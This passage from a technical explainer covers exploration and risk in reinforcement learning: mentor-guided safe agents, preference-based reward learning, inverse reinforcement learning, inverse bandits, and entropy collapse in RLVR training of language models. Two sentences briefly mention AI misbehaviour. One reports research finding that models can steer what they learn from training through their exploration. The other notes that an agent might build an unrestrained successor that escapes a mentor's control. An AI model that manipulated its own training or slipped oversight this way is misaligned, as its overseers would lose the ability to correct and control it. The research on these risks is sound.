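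They describe the agent's regret against its best mentor as order T^(2/3 + ε) after T steps, for any ε above zero. The main theorem, however, limits the sum of the *squared* gaps between the mentor's value and the agent's. Squaring makes small gaps count for less, so the same bound would allow the ordinary gaps to add up to about T^(5/6). Over a million steps, before constants and logarithms, T^(5/6) is 100,000, while T^(2/3) is 10,000. The theorem also implies that the number of steps with a gap above any fixed size grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε).

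The constants are large too. One term in the bound is 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). With L = 99, this term exceeds T until T reaches about 2 × 10¹⁴, so until then the bound holds even if the gap is as large as possible at every step. As with the other asymptotic results, the bound shows that the agent eventually learns, but it doesn't predict how a real agent would perform.

The safety result concerns events that a short program can recognise. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that decides whether an event E has just occurred. If

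L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a constant, the agent's own policy will never be the first to cause E. A mentor has to cause it first.

The argument reverses the one about the button, in which an agent that had to become optimal in every environment kept pressing because pressing might bring very high reward. Among the environments this agent considers is one that behaves normally until E happens and then gives a reward of −L forever. Nothing the agent observes before E happens can rule this environment out. Its prior probability is roughly 2^(−K(E)), so causing E carries an expected loss of roughly L × 2^(−K(E)). If L is large enough, this loss outweighs any possible reward, and the agent avoids causing E.

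Each additional bit in the description of E doubles the L that the agent needs. If K(E) + C were 30, L would have to be about a billion, and the regret bound includes a term that grows with the cube of L. Complicated disasters need long descriptions, so they are the hardest to guard against.

The agent also can't distinguish good new events from bad ones. If the mentor in the running example always pulls the safe arm, "the agent pulls the risky arm" is a simple event that has never happened, and with a large L the agent will never cause it. It will earn 0.5 a round forever, 0.1 less than it could. More adventurous mentors would help, but the safety result depends on how good the mentors are. They may also have to take over in situations that none of them would have got into.

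No computer can run the agent as defined, because its beliefs cover every environment a program can describe and can't be calculated exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks might approximate it, but they report no experiments. They also point out that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

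## Learning the reward from feedback and from behaviour

Every agent so far has received its reward as a number after each action. For a task such as cooking a meal or summarising a book, nobody knows how to write a formula for that number. A program can instead estimate the reward from people's answers to questions or from another agent's choices. Exploration and risk settings then affect both the estimated reward and the policy the agent learns from it.

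### Learning from comparisons

In *preference-based* reinforcement learning, a teacher watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The program fits a reward function to these answers. It usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the teacher prefers clip 1 to clip 0 with probability

exp(R₁)/(exp(R₁) + exp(R₀)),

where R₁ and R₀ are the estimated rewards summed over each clip. If the totals differ by 0.5, the teacher picks the better clip 62% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. The program adjusts the reward function until the teacher's actual answers are as probable as possible. The agent then acts to maximise the estimated reward, the program asks the teacher about clips of the new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

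The length of the clips matters when outcomes are random. Suppose the teacher in the running example compares single pulls and never makes a mistake. A win is better than the safe 0.5 and a loss is worse, so the teacher picks the risky arm 60% of the time. A model with one reward per arm would correctly rank the risky arm above the safe one. But the teacher would give the same answers if a win paid only 0.8, which would lower the risky arm's mean to 0.48, and the model would then wrongly rank it above the safe arm. With clips of 50 pulls, the teacher picks the risky arm in 90% of comparisons at the original payout and in only 34% at the lower one, so the model ranks the arms correctly in both cases.

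### A bonus for disagreement

The teacher can only judge what the agent does. If the first few answers turn the agent away from the risky arm, later clips won't include it, and the estimate stays wrong, as it does for the greedy agent. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by fitting three reward models to the same answers. The models start from different random parameters and train on different random batches. The agent maximises

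mean of the three estimates + c × their standard deviation,

where c starts at 0.05 and shrinks by a fixed fraction at every step. The models tend to agree on behaviour the teacher has often judged and disagree on the rest, so the bonus draws the agent towards behaviour that the teacher's answers haven't settled. After each round of questions, the program recalculates the rewards and bonuses for all its stored experience.

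The bonus is at most about 0.06 per step, because estimated rewards lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the three models' reward estimates are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 for the risky arm, and all 0.5 for the safe arm. The risky arm's estimates have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.24, so the agent would try it only if c were above 0.41. With c = 0.05 the bonus can change only close decisions, though small differences add up over a long run.

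Liang and colleagues tested the method, called RUNE, on simulated robot tasks. The teacher was a program that compared the true total rewards without error. The table gives average success rates at the end of training, for a full budget of questions and for half of it.

| Task | Questions | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 10,000 / 5,000 | 0.98 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
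| Sweep Into | 10,000 / 5,000 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.90 |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 / 2,500 | 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
| Door Open | 4,000 / 2,000 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Door Close | 1,000 / 500 | 1.00 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Window Close | 1,000 / 500 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Button Press | 20,000 / 10,000 | 0.46 / 0.35 | 0.64 / 0.51 |

On every task, the agent with the bonus did at least as well with half the questions as the agent without the bonus did with all of them. But each figure is an average of only five runs. On Sweep Into with 10,000 questions, the agent without the bonus had a success rate of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.4, which four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce. The agreement across the seven tasks is therefore better evidence than the result on any one task.

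More general exploration bonuses, such as those for prediction error or the entropy of visited states, also sped up learning, but RUNE learned fastest on the tasks where Liang and colleagues compared them. On Door Open, its estimated reward was also closer to the true reward. A human teacher would make mistakes, though, and RUNE's bonus can't detect a mistake the teacher makes consistently, because all three reward models would learn it from the same answers and their predictions would still agree.

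### When to be optimistic about a learned reward

RUNE is optimistic, because it adds uncertainty to the estimated reward. A *pessimistic* agent subtracts it. A designer can also build either attitude into the way the program fits the reward. An optimistic program would pick the reward function that maximises

log-probability of the answers + b × value of the best policy under that reward function.

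Among reward functions that explain the answers about equally well, it prefers one that promises more.

In the single-pull comparisons above, let the safe arm's reward be 0 and let d be the risky arm's estimated advantage. Suppose the teacher has picked the risky arm in only 4 of 10 comparisons. Luck this bad or worse occurs in one run in six. The ordinary fit gives d = ln(4/6) = −0.41, so the agent takes the safe arm. With b = 3, the best fit is d = ln(7/3) = 0.85, as if the teacher had picked the risky arm in 7 of the 10 comparisons, so the agent tries it. If the count were 40 out of 100, b would have to exceed 10 for the agent to try the risky arm. The optimism from a fixed b therefore fades as answers accumulate.

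A pessimistic program puts a minus sign in front of b. With b = 3, the agent takes the risky arm only if the teacher has picked it in at least 9 of 10 comparisons, or at least 54 of 100.

Pessimism can help even an agent whose only goal is a high expected return, because its estimates contain errors and choosing the highest estimate favours arms whose errors are positive. If its beliefs were accurate and it couldn't learn any more, it should choose the arm with the highest average under those beliefs. Suppose the agent knows that one arm has a reward of 0.6. A hundred others have a true reward of 0.5, but the agent's estimates of them have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of those estimates averages 0.75, so the agent almost always picks one of the worse arms. If it first subtracts two standard deviations from each uncertain estimate, it picks the known arm in about seven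 runs out of eight.

In an ordinary bandit, the agent would discover such an error by pulling the arm, because the rewards would average 0.5 instead of 0.75. A learned reward model, however, returns 0.75 on every pull until someone asks the teacher new questions and refits the model. Further experience of the environment is therefore not enough to justify optimism about a learned reward.

Optimism is right when the teacher will answer questions about the agent's new behaviour, the agent will have time to use the answers, and a bad trial does no lasting harm. The agent can then use the answers to correct its overestimates one by one. Pessimism is right when the teacher has stopped answering, or when the answers won't cover what the agent does next. But a pessimistic agent can miss a good option. If one of the hundred uncertain arms had a reward of 0.8, the agent would pick it in only about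 half of all runs, and in the others it would never discover the arm's reward.

As RUNE's bonus shrinks, the agent moves from optimism towards neutrality. After the last question has been answered, a designer could go further and subtract the disagreement when choosing the final policy.

### Choices that reveal caution

*Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates a reward function from another agent's behaviour. The observer sees the choices but not the rewards, and usually assumes that the other agent maximises expected return.

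In the running example, an agent with entropic risk parameter β = −1 knows both arms and always takes the safe one, because β is below the threshold of −0.81. An observer who assumes the agent is risk-neutral concludes that the risky arm's mean reward is less than 0.5, although it is 0.6. If the observer then trains a risk-neutral agent on that estimate, the new agent also takes the safe arm and earns an average of 0.1 less per round than it would from the risky arm.

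An agent with entropic risk β takes the safe arm whenever the risky arm's win probability is below

1/(1 + exp(β/2)),

which is 0.5 for β = 0, 0.62 for β = −1 and 0.73 for β = −2. Watching the agent take the safe arm a thousand times reveals no more than watching it once. The observer needs different choices. If the agent refuses a gamble with a known 60% chance of winning but accepts one with a 65% chance, β must lie between −1.24 and −0.81, and its refusal of an arm with unknown odds then says more about the arm.

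*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) analyses the problem that behaviour in a single environment only partly identifies a risk attitude, and describes how to design further environments to narrow the possibilities. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) estimates risk preferences in a grid world and a ride-sharing problem. It notes that, in practice, the most informative choices may expose people to so much risk that they refuse to take part.

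*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) estimates a person's risk attitude and costs together, extending earlier work by Majumdar and colleagues. It covers all *coherent* risk measures, a family that includes CVaR and the plain average but not mean-variance or entropic risk. An agent with a coherent risk measure behaves as if an opponent chose the outcome probabilities from a fixed set, called the *risk envelope*, as described earlier for CVaR. A larger envelope makes the agent more cautious.

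For the risky arm, the envelope is a range of loss probabilities, and the agent values the arm at 1 minus the highest of them. If the observer varies the safe payment and sees the agent switch to the risky arm when the payment drops below 0.3, the highest loss probability in the envelope must be 0.7. The true loss probability is 0.4, so the agent's choices match a CVaR level of 0.57.

When the costs are known, the program starts with every possible probability distribution and, after each observed choice, removes those that conflict with it. In a simulation with three possible disturbances, it predicted new actions accurately after about ten examples. Each action consisted of five continuous numbers, so it gave far more information than a choice between two arms. For decisions with several steps, Singh and colleagues instead look for the envelope and costs that make the observed behaviour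 most probable.

They tested this second method on ten people in a driving simulator. Each person had to follow a car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, that car held its course, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. They fitted the model to one minute of driving and tested it on another minute.

For one driver, who stayed about six car lengths behind, the risk-sensitive model's errors in predicting following distance were on average 22% smaller than the risk-neutral model's. The penalties fitted to this driver for things like distance and jerky acceleration were almost the same in both models, so the improvement came mainly from the risk measure. For a driver who stayed about three car lengths behind, the two models did about equally well. Across all ten drivers, the improvement ranged from 2.6% to 22%.

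### Caution or pessimistic beliefs

The cautious driver's envelope gave braking a probability between 0.5 and 0.85, although the true probability was 0.3. Nobody had told the drivers the true probabilities. This driver may have disliked the risk of a collision, or may have believed that the other car would brake more often than it did. Singh and colleagues consider it an advantage that one envelope covers both explanations, and it is an advantage for predicting the driver's next move. But we can't use the envelope to predict whether the driver would move closer to the other car after learning the true probabilities.

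Gagne and Dayan faced the same ambiguity when they fitted CVaR levels to people's choices in a two-stage psychological test. The variance in their model represented people's uncertainty about the reward probabilities, so the fitted level combined a dislike of chance with a dislike of unknown odds.

In *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, Shen and Dayan (2025) tried to estimate caution and beliefs separately. They used data from an experiment by Akiti and colleagues, in which 26 mice could explore an unfamiliar object in a familiar arena. All the mice first approached cautiously, keeping their tails behind them. Seventeen later approached with their tails exposed, and nine never did. There was no predator, so a mouse that stayed near the object long enough could learn that it was safe.

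In Shen and Dayan's model, a mouse plans ahead using its beliefs about the chance that a predator will detect it. A bonus encourages it to explore, and a CVaR level sets its aversion to risk. The model reproduced many of the differences between mice, but it could not separate risk aversion from pessimism, because a timid mouse's behaviour fitted equally well with high risk aversion and moderate fears or with lower risk aversion and greater fears. In either case, the mouse left the object it was exploring too soon to learn that its fears were wrong.

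The model could also fit all the behaviour by assuming that the mice were risk-neutral and differed only in their beliefs, but not by assuming that they shared beliefs and differed only in risk aversion. This doesn't show that the mice were risk-neutral, because beliefs about the predator had six adjustable parameters and risk aversion had only one. Another result suggests that the fits did not properly separate beliefs from risk aversion. Mice that had met the object before appeared more tolerant of risk than the bravest of the others, which would be surprising if risk tolerance were a stable trait.

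More evidence should separate the two explanations, as in the earlier test with recorded pulls, because it corrects mistaken beliefs but leaves risk aversion unchanged. Shen and Dayan suggest that a well-chosen series of environments might distinguish them. Their model also predicts that forced exposure to the object would speed up the change to confident approach.

How much evidence this takes depends on how firmly the agent holds its beliefs. Suppose a risk-neutral agent starts with a belief equivalent to 4 wins in 20 pulls of the risky arm. If an observer shows it 60 wins in 100 pulls, its estimate of the win rate rises to 64/120 = 0.53, and it switches to that arm. If it starts with a belief equivalent to 200 wins in 1,000 pulls, the same evidence raises its estimate only to 260/1,100 = 0.24. The agent still takes the safe arm, so the test would wrongly classify it as risk-averse.

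### What a learner's mistakes reveal

An agent that has finished learning shows which arm it prefers but not by how much. An agent that is still learning reveals more, because it gives up quickly on a terrible arm and slowly on one that is nearly the best. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) call the task of estimating rewards from such behaviour the *inverse bandit* problem. The observer sees which arm the learner pulls in each round but not the rewards. The observer also knows the mean reward of the best arm, though not which arm it is. Without that number, the observer could estimate only the gaps between arms, because adding the same amount to every reward would not change the learner's behaviour.

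They prove a limit on how accurate any estimate can be. Let n be the number of times the learner pulls an inferior arm. For win-or-lose arms with means between 0.25 and 0.75, there is always an alternative problem such that, in it or in the true one, the observer's expected error is at least

(1/16) × min{1, 1/√E[n]}.

This is because even an observer who saw all n rewards could only average them. If the safe arm in the running example won half the time instead of always giving 0.5, the average of its rewards after 2,500 pulls would have a standard error of 0.01. An observer who sees no rewards can't expect a much more accurate estimate.

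To halve the error, the learner must therefore pull the inferior arm four times as often. With two arms, this quadruples the regret, so a learner with low regret provides little information about the reward.

But an observer can't always learn from wasted pulls. An *explore-then-commit* learner pulls arms at random for a fixed period, such as the first 10,000 of a million rounds, then always pulls the arm with the best average. Its choices during the random period don't depend on whether the inferior arm wins 50% of the time or 10%, and its later choices reveal only which arm looked better. The observer therefore can't estimate the gap between the arms, however long the random period lasts. Exploration reveals the gap only if the learner adjusts it in response to the rewards.

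Guo and colleagues construct accurate estimators for two kinds of learner that do this. The first, *successive elimination*, pulls all remaining arms in turn. After n pulls of each, it drops any arm whose average is more than 2C below the best, where

C = √(2 ln T/n)

and T is the total number of rounds. At the moment the learner drops an arm, the gap between the averages must be close to 2C. The observer can calculate C from the number of pulls, so the last pull of an arm reveals its estimated gap. In the running example with a million rounds, the learner drops the inferior arm after about 11,000 pulls, and 2C is then 0.1, the true gap. If early bad luck led the learner to drop the arm after 9,000 pulls, the observer would estimate a gap of 0.11.

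The second estimator is for upper confidence bound learners that use C as their bonus. When such a learner switches from the inferior arm back to the best one, the two arms' scores are nearly equal, so the difference between their values of C must be close to the gap between their averages. The observer estimates the gap from the last such switch. In the running example, this switch comes after about 2,500 pulls of the inferior arm, when the two values of C are about 0.105 and 0.005.

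Successive elimination has about four times the regret of the other learner, but its observer's estimates are more accurate, with a typical error of about 0.007 compared with 0.01. In general, the error of both estimators matches the lower limit up to constants and a logarithmic factor.

A simpler estimator would use only the total number of pulls, because efficient learners pull an inferior arm roughly ln T/gap² times. But the exact multiple varies between arms, so the estimate's error doesn't shrink as the run gets longer. The observer has to know the learner's rule. An observer who knows the form of C but not its constant will get all the gaps wrong by the same factor, but can still conclude, for example, that arm 2 is twice as far behind as arm 3.

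In simulations with two arms, the squared error fell roughly in proportion to regret, as the theory predicts. Guo and colleagues also applied the method to choosing a charging procedure for batteries, where each procedure is an arm and the battery's lifetime is the reward. With 20 procedures, the estimates improved as the search got longer, so one could roughly estimate how good the rejected procedures were from a record of which ones a laboratory tried. The lifetimes came from distributions fitted to a mix of real measurements and physical simulations, and the learner was a program that followed a rule the observer knew, which people rarely do so exactly.

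### Recovering beliefs instead of rewards

People often choose at random, but Guo and colleagues leave learners that do so to later work. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) study such learners in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*. Their observer has a different target, the learner's beliefs about the gaps between arms, whether or not those beliefs are true.

Their reference learner keeps a normally distributed belief about each arm, with mean m and standard deviation s. It pulls the arm with probability

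q = v((m − k)/s),

where v is a fixed increasing function and k is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a suitable v, this closely approximates Thompson sampling. The observer works backwards. Applying the inverse of v to q and multiplying by s gives m − k, and subtracting one arm's result from another's removes the unknown k. The observer can calculate s from the number of pulls, provided the learner's initial uncertainty and the noise in the rewards are known.

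Suppose v is the cumulative normal distribution, the learner's initial beliefs have variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.25. If the learner has pulled the risky arm 60 times and the safe arm 40 times, and now chooses the risky arm with probability 0.7, it must believe that the risky arm is better by 0.075. With only 6 and 4 pulls, the same probability would imply a believed gap of 0.23, because the learner would be much less certain of its estimates.

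This calculation becomes unreliable when the learner is nearly certain to pull one arm. Under the normal distribution, raising a probability from 99% to 99.9% changes the estimated gap about 34 times as much as an equal increase near 50%. Petriconi and colleagues therefore estimate gaps only in rounds when the learner pulls an arm other than its usual one and both arms have at least a minimum probability. These rounds become rare as the learner settles on one arm.

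The observer also needs to know the probabilities, and a single choice doesn't reveal them. One solution is for the learner to update its beliefs only between batches of rounds, so that the observer can count how often the learner chooses each arm within a batch. With four arms and 20,000 rounds, batches of 500 give estimates that are all within 0.094 of the true probabilities with 95% confidence, and batches of 2,000 reduce this to 0.043. But larger batches make the learner slower to respond to what it observes.

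Petriconi and colleagues prove that the error stays small even if the learner doesn't follow the reference rule exactly, as long as its choice probabilities and beliefs are close to those of the reference learner. They tested this in 100 simulations with four arms, using Thompson sampling and two other randomised rules. Their main measure of error fell as the runs got longer, but it divides by the total number of rounds, including the growing number in which the learner pulls its favourite arm and the observer has nothing to estimate. In the informative rounds alone, the average error levelled off. The researchers also gave the program the exact choice probabilities and left out runs in which the learner differed too much from the reference. How well the method works on people is still unknown.

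Beliefs are easier to recover than rewards because the observer doesn't have to correct the learner's mistakes. If bad luck has convinced the learner that the risky arm averages 0.4, a perfect observer will recover 0.4. That estimate is correct for predicting the learner's next choice, but too low to use for deciding which arm to pull.

Both inverse-bandit methods also assume that the learner compares average rewards. If it instead compares entropic scores with β = −1, it scores the risky arm at 0.477 even when it knows the arm perfectly. An observer who mistakes that score for an average reward will conclude that the risky arm is 0.023 worse than the safe one, when it is 0.1 better. Longer observation won't correct this, so the observer has to find out separately how the learner treats risk, for example by offering it gambles with known odds.

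## Setting exploration and risk when training language models

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right, so the reward doesn't have to be estimated from people's answers. It can check the final answer to a maths problem, for example, or run tests on a piece of code. Training a language model with these checks is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), and engineers now use it widely to improve reasoning. The model still learns only from the answers it produces, so, like the greedy agent, it can keep repeating what has worked and never find a better approach.

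### Learning from a group of answers

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. The question is the state, the complete answer is the action, and the model is the policy. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the model writes several answers to each question, and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The program then calculates an *advantage* for each answer, which *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) gives as

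(reward − group mean)/(group standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 answers out of 16 are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including tokens that had nothing to do with the result.

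If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a question once in 1,000 attempts gets a correct answer in only 1.6% of its groups of 16. The running example has the same problem. If a policy pulls the safe arm 99% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight pulls contain only safe pulls. All eight rewards are then 0.5, so the policy doesn't change.

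Training therefore can't directly reinforce an answer that the model never samples. Training on other questions may still make that answer more likely, because all questions share the same network, but no reward steers that change towards the right answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that RLVR without outside exploration mainly reweights answers the model could already produce. Jang, Falck and colleagues found in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that models can also influence what they learn from training through what they explore.

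Researchers measure the results in two ways. *Pass@1* is the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, and *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k answers is. If p is the chance of solving a given question in one attempt, pass@k for that question is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose one model solves each question on 30% of its attempts, and another always solves 40% of the questions and never solves the rest. The second has the higher pass@1 (40% compared with 30%), but its pass@8 is still 40%, while the first model's is 94%. A high pass@k is most useful when something, such as a program's tests, can pick out the correct answer.

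### Why the answers become less varied

Suppose two methods always give the right answer to a question. The model uses method A 60% of the time and method B 10% of the time, and answers wrongly the other 30%. The mean reward is 0.7, so both methods have an advantage of 0.3 (without dividing by the standard deviation) and wrong answers have an advantage of −0.7. In a simple softmax policy, the average update changes each option's score by its probability times its advantage. With a step size of 1, A gains 0.18, B gains 0.03 and wrong answers lose 0.21.

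After the update, the model uses A 67.5% of the time and B 9.7%. B becomes less likely even though it is always correct, because A is sampled more often and gains more. The entropy drops from 0.90 to 0.83. If the updates continue, B's share tends to zero. The reward never counteracts this, because a model that always uses A gets as much reward as one that uses both.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, worked out the effect on single tokens. If a token with probability p gets advantage A, the entropy H at that position changes at a rate of −A × Φ(p), where

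Φ(p) = p(ln p + H) − Σ π²(ln π + H),

and the sum runs over all possible tokens. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, Φ is 0.14, −0.33 and −0.32. Rewarding the common token lowers entropy, and rewarding either of the others raises it by more than twice as much. But the model chooses the common token 70% of the time, and the effects cancel exactly on average if every token gets the same advantage. Entropy therefore falls because correct answers tend to contain tokens the model already favours. The model then samples rare tokens even less often, which speeds up the decline.

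This decline is called *entropy collapse*. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its average entropy per token began at about 0.25, dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and soon came close to zero. In a run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps.

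Some decline in randomness is desirable as a model learns the right answer. The decline becomes harmful when training continues after pass@1 has stopped improving. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also links stronger collapse to worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence is a poorer guide to its accuracy.

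### The usual settings

Raising the *sampling temperature* makes rare tokens appear more often in the training data. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 1.5 instead of 1 raises the second to 19%. But it does this at every position, including those where only one token is right. If each token has a 0.1% chance of ruining a 1,000-token answer, 37% of answers survive. If a higher temperature triples that chance, only 5% do. Higher temperature also leaves the objective unchanged, so training can cancel a temperature of 1.5 by making the model's scores 1.5 times larger. Luo and colleagues train at a temperature of 1.

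An *entropy bonus* does change the objective, but because language models have very large vocabularies, many of the alternatives it preserves may be useless. Suppose one token is worth 1 and 100,000 others are worth nothing. Under the softmax formula derived earlier for the best policy with an entropy bonus, a coefficient of 0.1 gives the good token a probability of only 18%. With only one worthless alternative, its probability would be above 99.99%. *PAEC* (2026) makes the same objection, that raising entropy uniformly can shift probability to unlikely tokens.

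*Asymmetric clipping* affects how quickly rare tokens can become more likely. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers. Once a rewarded token's probability reaches 1.2 times its value at the start of the batch, clipping removes further incentive to raise it. A lower limit of 0.8 works the same way for penalised tokens. A token at 80% can reach 96% in one batch, but a token at 1% can reach only about 1.2%. *Clip-higher*, from the 2025 algorithm DAPO, raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. Over ten batches, the rare token could then grow to about 12% instead of 6%.

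Xu and colleagues found that the tokens blocked by the upper limit were mostly ones whose updates would have raised entropy, which explains why clip-higher helps. The method has no effect if the program makes only one update per batch, because the probabilities haven't yet changed. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. AIME 2024 is a US school competition with 30 problems.

| Method | Average accuracy on six benchmarks | Pass@32 on AIME 2024 | Entropy during training |
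|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5% | 59.8% | Falls to nearly zero |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1% | 61.3% | Falls to nearly zero |
| Entropy bonus of 0.01 | 47.8% | 50.1% | Grows out of control after about 400 steps |
| Clip-higher | 49.8% | 57.7% | Falls less, but oscillates |

The entropy bonus and clip-higher both raised accuracy over ordinary GRPO but lowered pass@32 on AIME, so the extra randomness didn't help the model solve more of these problems. Making one update per batch did better on both measures, even though entropy collapsed. The comparison is imperfect because the one-update version also used a higher learning rate, and Xu and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its scores on the benchmarks used for the comparison. They also report a higher pass@8 than pass@16 for the entropy bonus, which is impossible if both were calculated from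 the same set of answers.

A *KL penalty* keeps the model close to the one it started from. The program maximises

expected reward − c × KL(policy, starting model),

and the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(reward/c), then rescales. All correct answers to a question grow by the same factor, so the penalty preserves their proportions. With c = 0.5, the best policy in the earlier example uses method A 81% of the time and method B 13.5%, whereas without the penalty B would disappear.

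The penalty also keeps rare answers rare. With the same c, a model that starts with a 0.1% chance of solving a question can reach only 0.7%. Luo and colleagues, like many others, leave out the penalty. The penalty may also fail to preserve variety in practice, because training doesn't always reach the best policy. In *LAD*, Li and Li (2026) tested GRPO with a KL penalty towards a recent version of the policy, on a bandit with 50 arms and three groups of good ones. In theory the best policy covered all three groups, but GRPO concentrated on one arm. Their method, which trains the policy to match a target distribution directly, found all three groups. On six maths benchmarks it averaged 40.1%, compared with 37.3% for GRPO.

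### Controlling entropy token by token

In 2025, Cui and colleagues fitted a simple curve to the entropy H and test score R of models during training:

R = b − a exp(H),

where a and b are constants for a given model and training setup. In this picture, the model trades entropy for reward, and its score can't rise above b − a, which it reaches when entropy is zero. If entropy starts at 0.25, the model has made half of the possible gain by the time entropy has fallen to 0.13. The curve made entropy look like a budget that training should spend slowly. But the two versions of GRPO in the table both end near zero entropy with scores 4.6 points apart, so the ceiling depends on how the model is trained as well as on how much entropy it has used.

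Cui and colleagues also attributed the decline in entropy to the covariance between how likely a token is and how much an update changes its score. Entropy falls when updates raise the scores of likely tokens or lower those of unlikely ones. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, found in 11 training runs that this covariance correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals. Other proposed causes include the reuse of old samples and early overconfidence at a few important decisions, according to *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026).

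Xu and colleagues use the direction of each token's effect to control what they call *entropy flow*. They estimate whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy, multiply the first kind by 1 + λ and the second by 1 − λ, and choose λ so that the two cancel:

λ = (total decrease − total increase)/(total decrease + total increase).

If some updates would lower entropy by a total of 3 units and others would raise it by 1, λ is 0.5, and both totals become 1.5. The method, OPEFO, kept entropy stable on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and raised average accuracy to 52.4%, compared with 50.1% for GRPO with one update per batch. Pass@32 on AIME 2024 rose from 61.3% to 62.4%, a small gain for a test of 30 problems. On Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy rose from 50.1% to 51.9%.

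The average λ was about 0.001, so a tiny imbalance can apparently add up to a collapse over many steps. Luo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by reweighting tokens. Their method, STARE, finds the 10% of tokens in successful answers to which the model gave the lowest probability, and multiplies their advantages by 1.1, but only when average entropy is below 0.3. Without that condition, even a weight of 1.01 slowed the collapse, while 1.05 made entropy grow steadily and 2 made it diverge. The selected tokens included words such as "but" and "instead", which often begin a change of approach.

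| Model and task | GRPO baseline | STARE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, short reasoning | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, short reasoning | 46.1% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base, short reasoning | 56.1% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, long reasoning | 62.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, long reasoning | 58.5% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, using tools | 53.9% | 59.4% |

These are average accuracies on six maths benchmarks. The baseline is an improved GRPO that Luo and colleagues trained themselves, which makes it a fairer comparison than the many scores they quote from other papers. On the 7B model in the first row, the baseline's AIME scores stopped improving after about 1,000 steps, while STARE's kept rising until step 5,000. Preventing a collapse therefore seems most useful in long runs.

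### Whether total entropy measures useful exploration

Suppose a model has eight equally likely answers to a question, four right and four wrong. Its entropy is ln 8 = 2.08. One training method removes all the wrong answers and leaves the four right ones equally likely. Another removes three of the right answers and moves their probability to the fourth, leaving the wrong answers as likely as before. Both methods reduce the entropy to 1.39, although the first model is now always right and the second is still right only half the time.

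Yu and colleagues separate these cases by splitting the entropy of complete answers into three parts:

entropy of success or failure + p × entropy among correct answers + (1 − p) × entropy among wrong answers,

where p is the probability of success. In the first model, all 1.39 comes from variety among correct answers. In the second, none of it does. Half comes from uncertainty about success and half from variety among wrong answers. They also divide the correct answers by mathematical strategy, since two answers may use the same strategy in different words.

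They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with six methods on 8,000 problems, and found that entropy didn't predict which method would be most accurate. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet it raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 48.6% to 61.0% for the smaller model and from 36.0% to 71.0% for the larger one. In all 12 final models, token entropy was also higher in failed answers than in successful ones. This held when they compared answers to the same questions, although in two cases the difference could have been due to chance. Raising entropy indiscriminately may therefore mostly preserve uncertainty in wrong answers.

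*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) makes a similar argument and proposes rewarding only the spread among verified answers, which it calls "effective entropy". This avoids encouraging new kinds of wrong answers, but it can't help on questions the model has never answered correctly.

The argument against total entropy is convincing for accuracy, but less so for coverage. Of the methods with a reported score at both model sizes, GTPO had the lowest pass@64, at 85.6% and 89.6%, down from 92.8% and 94.8% before training. It also kept the smallest share of the original variety in correct strategies. Entropy close to zero may be a useful warning, even if moderate levels are a poor guide to which method is better.

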